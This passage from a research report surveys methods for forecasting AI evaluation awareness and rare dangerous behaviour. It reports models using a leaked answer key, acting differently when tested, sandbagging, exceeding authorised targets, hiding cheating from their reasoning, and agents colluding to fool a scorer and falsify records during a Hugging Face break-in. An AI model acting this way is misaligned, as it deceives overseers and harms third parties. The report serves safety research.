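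A simpler version of this experiment adds one sentence to the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat, with or without a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the sentence cut cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but cheating by Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. Four days earlier, peralice had written that current models lacked this ability.

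These are quick results from one task, and peralice calls them very tentative. The 27-point gap isn't quite ED, because the model was being tested both times and may have suspected this even without the added line. Still, the effect seems to have gone from almost nothing to large between two versions released a little over two months apart. As recently as June 2026, Anthropic had reported only modest behavioural effects of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 5.

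A falling rate of misbehaviour is hard to interpret for the same reason. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of failures does not establish reliability in other settings and should be considered alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. A forecaster can't tell how much of the drop from 48% to zero would carry over to real use.

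### Studying a simpler ability

If situational awareness depends on some simpler ability, researchers can measure that ability in today's models and extrapolate the trend. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues proposed out-of-context reasoning as one such ability. It means using facts learned in training when nothing in the prompt mentions them. A model trained on a paper about a safety test would need this ability to recognise the test and recall how to pass it.

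The researchers invented seven chatbots and trained models on descriptions of them. One description was of a chatbot called Pangolin that answers in German. The researchers then asked the models how Pangolin would reply to a question about the weather. The prompt contained no examples and did not mention German, and the models could not reason in writing before answering. The reply had to be in German to be correct.

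At first this failed. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), got at most 6% of the answers right after training on 300 copies of each description. It had scored 2% before, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. Replacing the copies with 300 paraphrases of each description raised accuracy to 17%. With paraphrases and some worked examples from other invented chatbots, larger models did better than smaller ones in both families tested, GPT-3 and LLaMA-1.

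Even the smallest models learned to recite the descriptions, but they were worse at acting on them. Combining two facts was harder still. When the prompt named only the company that made Pangolin, a model had to recall both who made the chatbot and what language it speaks, and the best accuracy was 9%.

Another experiment tested whether such knowledge could help a model exploit its training. A small model could receive up to 1 point for each positive film review, plus a hidden bonus of 10 points for answering in German. A model trained on text about Pangolin found the bonus and soon answered in German 88% of the time, for an average reward of 9.16. A model without that training never found the bonus, and its average reward levelled off at 0.94.

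The same model looked incapable under one set-up and partly capable under another, scoring 6% and then 17%, so a forecast based on trends in this ability depends on how well the tests elicit it. Tests of out-of-context reasoning are also more useful for ruling out situational awareness than for predicting when it will arrive. If situational awareness requires out-of-context reasoning, a model that can't reason this way isn't situationally aware. But Berglund and colleagues stress that even a score near 100% on their tasks would not show that a model had a dangerous form of situational awareness.

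Later findings suggest that models now have much of this ability. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models can describe tendencies they picked up in training, such as making risky decisions or writing insecure code, without being trained to describe them. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) treats this finding as a further step in the same line of research.

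In March 2026, Anthropic reported a case similar to the one Berglund and colleagues had imagined. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 was working on BrowseComp, a test of web research, when it noticed that the questions were oddly specific, guessed which benchmark they came from, found the answer key and used it. The model wrote out its suspicion, whereas the 2023 experiments allowed no written reasoning because human overseers could read it. Models that can reason in writing may therefore recognise tests earlier than a trend in unwritten reasoning would suggest.

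### Watching for a precursor during training

Forecasters inside an AI company could also look for warning signs during a model's training. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried this with induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. A component that looks back at the previous token normally forms before induction appears. Howe trained 30 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, with identical settings but different random starting points. An alarm went off when this component's strength passed a fixed threshold.

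The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of training. Runs with later alarms almost always gained the ability later, with a rank correlation of 0.977. An alarm based on the training loss had the same correlation but gave a median of only 50 steps' notice, so a warning sign can be highly correlated with an event's timing and still come too late to be useful for forecasting.

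Howe's first rule added a fixed number of steps to the time of the alarm. This stopped working when the training settings changed: halving either the learning rate or the batch size made the gap about 2.3 times as long. A multiple held up better:

t_event ≈ 1.19 × t_alarm

with a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm. If the alarm comes at step 5,000, the forecast is step 5,950, and the range runs from 5,550 to 6,800. Howe fixed this range in advance, and the event fell inside it in all five new runs at a learning rate that earlier runs had not used.

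To check for false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not gain the ability. Ten such runs in a simple artificial language produced no false alarms. In another language, where looking at the previous token was useful for a different reason, all ten runs produced false alarms. Requiring an early sign in the model's behaviour as well as in its internal components removed them.

Howe states that none of this shows that the method works for frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Researchers don't know the precursors of most dangerous capabilities. A company trains its largest model only once and has no comparable training runs in which the capability cannot appear. For situational awareness, creating such a run might mean training a large model on text that never mentions language models.

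The alarm would also give little notice. If the same proportions held in a 90-day training run, it would go off about two weeks before an ability that appeared on the last day. A company would have time to schedule extra tests, but rarely enough to build a new safeguard.

### Testing models directly

Several later studies draw on the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine, Chughtai and colleagues published in 2024. It covers seven components of situational awareness. Some questions are about what the model is, such as whether it could better persuade someone with thoughtful messages or with charm and beauty. In others, the model must pick out its own writing. Another part has 400 short texts, half from tests and half from real use, which the model must tell apart. Because the dataset is public, newer models may have learned about it in training.

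Needham and colleagues built a larger sorting test in 2025, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "this is a test" score than it gives a randomly chosen real conversation. The best model reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on the transcripts of agents at work. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) reports that humans reached about 0.92 at most. Whether models outperform people depends on the test, since the median model beat all three groups of human volunteers on the short texts in AwarenessBench.

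The most recent test of this kind is Li and colleagues' EvalDetectBench, on which the best of 12 models scored 0.89. The newest model from each of three companies beat that company's older ones. OpenAI's scores rose from 0.78 to 0.80 to 0.83, and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87. Anthropic's rose most, from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus is a much larger type of model, so this rise partly reflects size. The difference between Needham and colleagues' 0.83 and the newer 0.89 isn't a reliable measure of progress either, because Li and colleagues changed both the transcripts and the questions.

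They also found a bias in the transcripts. Six models judged one another's real work, and all six rated the transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The model in the transcript explained 11% of the variation in the judgements, when it should have explained none. A different mix of transcripts can therefore change which model appears to be the most aware.

**From AUROC to a forecast.** The example question about situational awareness required a model to recognise 90% of tests with at most 5% false alarms. To compare an AUROC with that threshold, assume that a model's scores for tests and for real conversations follow bell curves of equal width, D standard deviations apart. Then

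AUROC = Φ(D/√2)

share of tests recognised = Φ(D − 1.645)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 1.645 corresponds to the 5% limit on false alarms.

| AUROC | D | Tests recognised at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 1.00 | 26% |
| 0.83 | 1.35 | 38% |
| 0.87 | 1.59 | 48% |
| 0.89 | 1.73 | 54% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 75% |
| 0.98 | 2.90 | 90% |

The best model in the study would recognise only about half of the tests. Google's step from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro raised D by 0.59, and its next models would need two to three more steps of that size. OpenAI's three models gained 0.26 in total, and the company would need about six more gains of that size. So either answer to the question looks possible by the end of 2027. The bell curves are only a rough assumption, since each model answered at most five questions about a transcript. The study did not cover newer models such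 as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, which may already be well ahead.

The choice of question can change a model's answer even when the transcript stays the same. GPT-5.4 almost never identified certain programming and office tasks as tests when asked about the motivation behind them, but usually did when asked where they came from. Asking about tests can also make a model more suspicious. This does not affect the AUROC if suspicion rises equally for tests and real conversations, because the AUROC depends only on how the model ranks them. No version of the method can detect a model that recognises a test and denies it.

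**Rates in system cards.** AI companies publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, with most major releases. These cards mostly show how often models mention, or act on, the possibility that they are being tested, which is a measure of propensity. The following figures come from Li and colleagues, Vishwarupe and colleagues, and cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Most are from system cards, and the rest are from other published research.

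| Model | What the testers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Runs of scheming tests with written reasoning about being in a test | Up to a third |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Written signs of awareness, from early to late in training | 20% to 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Transcripts of one alignment test with written signs of awareness | About 9% |
| Claude (version not given) | Internal signs of awareness in programming problems, a destructive-coding test and real conversations | 26%, 16% and under 1% |
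| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Audit transcripts in which internal signs of awareness connect to a choice | 43% |

Each row of the table counts something different, which is why awareness appears to rise, fall and rise again from top to bottom. Written signs also give only a lower bound on awareness, because a model may not express all of it. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 did not always put its awareness into words. OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task, and warns that such reasoning may not stay readable as training continues.

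The series behind the 43% is the best one for estimating a trend, because Anthropic scored four models in the same way. Opus 5 was at 32%, Mythos 5.1 at 35%, Opus 5.5 at 36% and Mythos 5.2 at 43%. Between the two Mythos models, the odds rose from 0.54 to 0.75, and another rise by the same factor would put the next version at about 51%. But the rate would fall if Anthropic made its audits more realistic, even if the next model were just as good at recognising tests. As cheema points out, the system card also gives little or no indication of whether awareness makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

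### Reading awareness from inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity don't have to rely on its answers. Nguyen and colleagues studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a downloadable model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, or stages of processing. At each layer, the model represents a token as a long list of numbers. The researchers took questions such as whether the model knew that it was in an evaluation, and recorded these numbers for the answers "yes" and "no". Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction called a linear probe:

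v = mean(a_yes) − mean(a_no)

After scaling v to length 1, they scored each new text by how far its tokens pointed in that direction on average:

s = mean(a_token · v)

Ranking the Situational Awareness Dataset's 400 short texts by s gave an AUROC of 0.82. Ranking them by length alone gave 0.58, and ranking them by the number of special characters gave 0.60, so the probe was detecting more than these simple cues.

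Researchers may be able to read a signal that the model does not use. When the same team told the model to do badly on purpose on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Shifting the model's internal activity along the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a note to the prompt suggesting that the model was in real use recovered 83%.

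Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied much the same method to models of different sizes. They reported a power law over 15 models from four families, with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. Such a law has the form

|AUROC − 0.5| = c × N^α

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants. They used the best layer of each model. If the law held, anyone who knew the size of a planned model could forecast its awareness before training began.

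They published a smoothed trend line without α or any measure of fit, and a forecast depends heavily on both. If a 70-billion-parameter model has an AUROC of 0.82, a model ten times as large would score about 0.86 with an α of 0.05, but just over 1 with an α of 0.2. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so any power law of this kind must eventually break down.

The line is also based on little data. The researchers left the Qwen family out of the main analysis, and they name only ten other models: five from Gemma, two each from Phi and Llama, and one from GPT-OSS. Scoring each model by its best layer slightly favours large models, since 80 layers give more chances of a lucky result than 32. The GPT-OSS model's score also changed substantially with the template that marks where the user's turn and the model's turn begin.

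Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested more sizes within each family.

| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | AUROC, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.71, 0.79, 0.79, 0.69, 0.75, 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 0.76, 0.66, 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | 0.87, 0.69 |

With 200 texts of each kind, chance can move these figures by about 0.05 either way, so the last few changes in the Qwen row may be noise. The fall in the Gemma row is too large to be noise. The smallest Llama model had the strongest internal signal, but when Manek asked it to sort the texts, only 51% of its usable answers were right.

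This is not a clean refutation, because Manek used Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, while Chaudhary and colleagues used Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. Qwen 2.5 is the only family that both studied, and neither found a steady rise there. Chaudhary and colleagues had excluded it over reports that its training data was contaminated with material from mathematics tests.

Manek looked for contamination in the awareness test itself. The Qwen models could not complete its questions from the first 60% of the text, and they predicted the questions' text less well than that of similar questions, so they had probably not memorised them. Neither check can rule out that a model was trained on a lot of text about AI testing in general. Whether that counts as contamination is debatable, since knowing how developers test models is part of situational awareness.

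Manek also found that the depth at which the signal was strongest varied with model size. It was strongest almost at the last layer in the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter Qwen models, but only 2% to 3% of the way through the layers in the two largest. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may represent the difference between tests and real use more abstractly. But a model has done very little processing by such an early layer, so the probe could equally be detecting wording or layout.

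Devbunova's experiments show that a prompt's format can mislead a probe trained to detect tests. Such probes are usually trained on benchmark questions and casual requests from real users, so format and purpose change together. Devbunova rewrote real requests as benchmark-style problems, and a probe trained in the usual way labelled 94.5% of them as tests. It also missed every test question written in a conversational style. A probe trained on all four combinations of format and purpose mislabelled 7.2% of the rewritten requests and recognised all of the conversational test questions.

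The improved probe may only have learned what each of the four collections looks like, since Devbunova tested it on other examples from the same collections. The study covered only one model, with 8 billion parameters. Chaudhary and colleagues built their probe from yes-or-no answers, so these error rates do not apply to it directly. But the team did not check whether their probe was sensitive to format.

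The cues that models use to recognize tests may also change with size. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models, the largest with about 14 billion parameters, to label texts as tests or real use and explain why. In models with under 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons concerned format or artificial details such as made-up websites. In models with around 12 billion, this fell to about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons concerned the purpose of the text or a benchmark the model remembered.

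Models' stated reasons may not be their real ones, but an experiment supports the same conclusion. Removing suspicious wording from prompts changed the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model's answer from "test" to "real use" 56% of the time, compared with 40.5% for the 12-billion-parameter version.

If Singh and Chaudhary are right, a trend line from the smallest models to the largest combines two different skills, noticing a test's format and working out its purpose. The power law therefore can't support a forecast for frontier models. Its exponent is also unknown, it fails within the most closely studied model families, and companies rarely publish the sizes of their best models. Forecasters should give far more weight to direct tests of recent models. Probes are still useful for checking those tests, because a model whose answers deny recognising tests deserves a closer look if a probe finds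 a strong internal signal.

### When a model mistakes reality for a test

A model can also do harm if it mistakes the real world for a simulation. Suppose testers tell a model that it is in a simulation, but a configuration error has connected it to the internet. If the model believes them, it could break into a real company's systems while trying to complete the exercise.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents related to model behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

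Better situational awareness might prevent an accident like the imagined break-in, so a forecast that it will improve isn't purely bad news. The break-in would be both a test and real use, so it would have no correct label in a benchmark that sorts transcripts into one or the other. Knowing whether a model can tell that its actions have real consequences would be more useful. One of the 20 questions in EvalDetectBench comes close to testing this by asking whether a subtly wrong answer would be likely to harm anyone in the real world.

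Such accidents also affect how much it matters when a model mistakes a real conversation for a test. The mistake does little damage if the model behaves better when it suspects a test, but it could cause an accident if the model takes more risks because it thinks nothing is real. Anyone forecasting evaluation awareness therefore also needs to forecast whether it will make the model more or less careful.

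According to Anthropic guidelines that cheema quotes, the company wants Claude to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Testers could measure progress towards this on an isolated copy of a real system. They would tell a model that it is in a simulation, gradually show it evidence that the system is real, and record how much evidence it sees before it stops to check.

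## Forecasting how often a model will behave dangerously

Even a model that behaves the same way in tests and in real use can surprise its developer, because people use it far more often than anyone can test it. Suppose testers run 1,000 independent trials and see no dangerous behaviour. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's rule for absent capabilities applies here too, and the highest rate that it can't rule out with 95% confidence is

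p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 dangerous answers in a million uses. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same upper limit, so lowering that limit to one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure.

This limit is an upper bound on how often the model misbehaves, not a forecast of the actual rate. A model that never misbehaves will pass the test, but one that misbehaves once in 2,000 uses will also pass about 61% of the time. To tell such models apart, testers need to learn more from each trial than whether the model misbehaved.

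### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Testers can learn more from each query by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the dangerous behaviour. (This is unrelated to capability elicitation.) A model may refuse one request 9,999 times out of 10,000 and another request every time. A tester who samples one answer to each will almost certainly see two refusals, even though the model occasionally complies with the first request.

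The queries with the highest elicitation probabilities often account for much of the risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts how high these probabilities will go as the number of queries, n, grows. It uses three measures of risk.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest elicitation probability among n queries | max(p₁, …, pₙ) |
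| Behaviour frequency | The share of queries with an elicitation probability above a threshold τ | P(p > τ) |
| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one dangerous answer if the model answers each of n queries once | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) |

Small probabilities bunch up near zero and no probability can exceed 1, so Jones and colleagues convert each one to a score before extrapolating:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

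A p of 0.0001 gives a score of −2.22, 0.001 gives −1.93, and 0.5 gives 0.37. The shape of the trend comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values of a random quantity follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, in which the share S of queries that score above ψ approximately follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

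ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. For the top query in n, S is 1/n, so

−ln n = aψ + b

ψ = −(ln n + b)/a

The paper prints the last line with a minus sign before b, which does not follow from the line before it. Converting the score back into a probability gives

−ln p = e^(−ψ) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

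Since a is negative, every tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same fraction. Suppose the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.0001 and the top query in 1,000 has a probability of 0.001. Then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91, and each further tenfold increase in n should reduce it by a quarter again.

| Number of queries | −ln p | Elicitation probability of the top query |
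|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5% |

Someone who saw p grow tenfold and simply kept multiplying by ten would forecast 10% for 100,000 queries and 100% for a million. The sign of b also matters. In this example a is about −8.0 and b about −22.4, so the printed formula would give the top query in 100 a probability of 97% instead of 0.01%.

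The other two measures can differ greatly from the first. If the same line described ordinary queries as well as the worst ones, the average elicitation probability would be about 0.0008%. A developer who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would have a 99% chance of seeing no dangerous answers. Over 100,000 queries, the chance of at least one dangerous answer would be about 54%, even though the worst query would get a safe answer 98% of the time. Only about one query in 6.6 million would have an elicitation probability above 10%. An attacker would therefore struggle to find a single request that works reliably, but could succeed by making many different ones.

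The extra information can help a lot. In the example, a thousand trials without a failure are consistent with up to 300 failures in 100,000 uses, whereas the fitted line predicts fewer than one.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To test their forecasts of misuse, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. In most experiments, they measured the probability the model assigned to one specific harmful text. This takes much less compute than sampling thousands of answers, but it misses harmful answers with different wording.

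The forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. For safety, it is better to overestimate the risk than to underestimate it. The table gives each method's average error as a factor, converted from the logarithms the researchers report.

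| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 50 | 250 |
| Behaviour frequency | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 20 | 300 |

An average error of a factor of 50 is hard to reconcile with 72% of forecasts being within a factor of ten, unless the remaining forecasts were very bad. Even if all of that 72% had been off by a factor of ten, the other 28% would have to be off by a factor of about 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so these errors were small in percentage points, but they would still matter in a deployment of a billion queries.

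Relying on ten scores makes the method sensitive to luck. In the invented example, suppose the top query in 1,000 had a probability of 0.0005 or 0.002 instead of 0.001. The forecast for 100,000 queries would then be 0.6% or 5.9% instead of 2%. Halving or doubling one measurement produces a tenfold range of forecasts, although fitting ten points reduces this effect somewhat.

Jones and colleagues also ran a more realistic version that took more computation, sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or at least a million answers in total. The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by 17 percentage points on average, and they were right 75% of the time about whether that risk would exceed 50%. Testers who can only sample answers can therefore use fewer different queries, but they won't necessarily use less computing time. The researchers suggest stopping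 early on queries that look unlikely to be among the worst, since only the top ten affect the forecast.

The method worked for some signs of misalignment as well as for misuse. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The method's average error in worst-query risk was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. Its advantage was smaller in the cases that most need a forecast, where no prompt in the test set had made the dangerous choice the more likely one. Its error there was 14 points, compared with 18 for the bell curve. A model's multiple-choice answers may also be weak evidence of how it acts as an agent.

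### When the queries or the model change

These forecasts all assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model's refusals and that users find new applications. A developer can reduce the mismatch by drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, though neither shows what people will ask a more capable model to do.

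How often models misbehave can vary greatly even when only the instructions change. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on the same 23 cybersecurity tasks with three versions of the instructions. Cheating fell from 33.0% under the ordinary instructions to 8.5% under the strictest, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. A developer who tested with the strictest version would underestimate cheating among users of the ordinary one by a factor of about four. However, stricter instructions made four of the models cheat more.

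A model may behave differently in use than in tests because it can tell when it is being tested, even if the wording is identical, or because it has since been updated. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a developer keeps updating a model after release, test results describe an earlier version. Extending a forecast to more queries does not account for changes in the model itself. To forecast the effect of those changes, a forecaster has to know what makes propensities rise or fall.

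### Why cheating rates do not follow capability

Cheating is a useful case because agents do it often enough to measure. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the average share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report this.

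The table shows seven of the 20 models. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
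| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. Knowing the developer doesn't narrow the range much, because the rates for Google's models alone run from 8.0% to 62.8%. The release date doesn't help much either, since Gray Swan dates its reports on Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon only six days apart.

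Low averages can also be misleading, because a model may behave dangerously much more often in some scenarios than in others. For example, a model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%. If a company's work resembled that one scenario, its agents would cheat at 25 times the average rate.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model AISI checked attempted to cheat in its cyber tests, with no clear trend as models became more capable. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs per model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. At this sample size, chance could easily explain the differences among the three OpenAI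 models. AISI concludes that cheating depends substantially on the details of training, including alignment training, and not just on raw capability.

The same model can have very different rates on different tests. GPT-5.6 Sol also went beyond its authorised target in 48% of OpenAI's runs with difficult or impossible tasks. A forecast of "the cheating rate" therefore has to specify the tasks as well as the model.

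Dangerous behaviour is also harder to count if models don't mention it. AISI found that models often left cheating out of their written reasoning, and when asked about it afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. A monitor that mainly reads written reasoning would therefore undercount cheating. The measured rate could also fall because models had learned to cheat without mentioning it, and a forecaster who extended that trend would wrongly predict a real improvement. AISI's monitor reads actions as well as reasoning, but AISI still treats its rates as lower bounds.

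Cheating can distort capability forecasts too. Under Kouremetis's ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. A trend in the pass rate would partly measure the models' tendency to cheat. The pass rate could jump when a developer changed how it trained its models, even if they had not become better at hacking.

### How training changes a propensity

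Most evidence on how cheating develops concerns reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automated, scores the model's work. A model may learn to do what its developers want or whatever the grader rewards. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other these preferences were swapped. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise. They used documents because a capable model might have recognised the test if the prompt had stated the grader's preference.

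The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in reinforcement learning, without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version kept its promise more often than the earlier one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a test in which it held that belief would have made it look more honest. Across 14 coding tests of harmless matters, such as a preferred style of quotation marks, the versions also sided with the grader more often as training went on. Their response to disagreements that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little.

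More reinforcement learning may not always make a model more reward-seeking. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find an increase in reward-seeking. This was one person's course project, and Olmo 3 may have had too little training of the relevant kind. Still, a pattern from one company's training run is a weak basis for forecasts about another's.

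A better forecast would start from what a particular training run rewards. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for this, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Its authors, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, say such measurements offer a shared basis for comparing and testing the qualitative arguments that now dominate discussion of why traits spread.

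A much simpler model than theirs shows why such pressures matter. Suppose an AI model cheats in 1% of its attempts, cheating gets 10% more reward than honest work, and each training step scales the frequency of each kind of attempt in proportion to its reward. The odds of cheating then grow by 10% per step.

| Training steps | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with cheating | 1% | 10% | 54% | 93% |

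If the grader caught enough cheating that cheating earned 10% less than honest work, the odds of cheating would be multiplied by 0.9 at each step, and cheating would almost vanish within 50 steps. Two equally capable models could therefore end up at opposite ends of Gray Swan's table because one was trained with a better grader. Real training is much messier, but a forecaster would probably learn more from knowing how well graders catch cheating than from a capability index.

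Developers might also get some warning before cheating becomes common. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained open models on programming problems with a grader that accepted some incorrect programs. At intervals they showed the model a fixed set of such programs and asked about each one. Their warning score is the share of these programs for which the model recognised that the program was wrong, that the grader would accept it, and why.

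The score passed 0.35 at about step 124, and sustained cheating (at least 25% of attempts) began around step 164. More usefully, the score distinguished between versions that all cheated less than 5% of the time. Twenty steps later, those with low scores cheated 5% of the time, while those with high scores cheated 37% of the time.

The same experiment shows that an estimate based only on a low rate of cheating can miss how close a model is to cheating again. When Beigi and colleagues replaced the flawed grader with a sound one partway through training, cheating fell from 40% to 3%, but the warning score hardly moved. After they brought the flawed grader back, cheating returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

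Like Howe's alarm for induction, this one has worked only in small experiments, in which the models wrote code and the researchers knew every flaw in the grader. The researchers also call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, so a developer could not yet rely on it to trigger a decision.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of exploit writing. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research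 prototype that the company did not intend to release.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, later listed what she had got wrong before the investigation began.

| | What Cotra had assumed | What the investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | A few agents that had escaped separately or shared one set-up | About 1,200 separate agents in contact, of which about 700 joined the attack |
| Cooperation | Agents occasionally coming across one another's files | More than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and agents that risked failing their own tasks to help the others |
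| Aims | Stealing the answers to the tasks | Mainly learning how the automated scorer worked, in order to fool it |
| Concealment | No sophisticated attempts, since none had come to light before | Extensive research into falsifying their own records, with small-scale success in about 7% of the transcripts studied |

Cotra, who specialises in AI risk, was wrong about an event that had already happened and that OpenAI had partly described in public. Someone forecasting it in June would have had even less information. Accurate cheating rates for single agents would not have corrected any of these four assumptions.

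The methods above could have helped with one part of the incident, the agents' search for ways to cheat. OpenAI had accidentally given most of these agents an impossible task. In AISI's most striking case of cheating, a configuration error had also made the task impossible. Impossible tasks may therefore be among the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and testers who remove them as mistakes will forecast too little cheating. Testers could improve their forecasts with little effort by leaving in a known share of these tasks.

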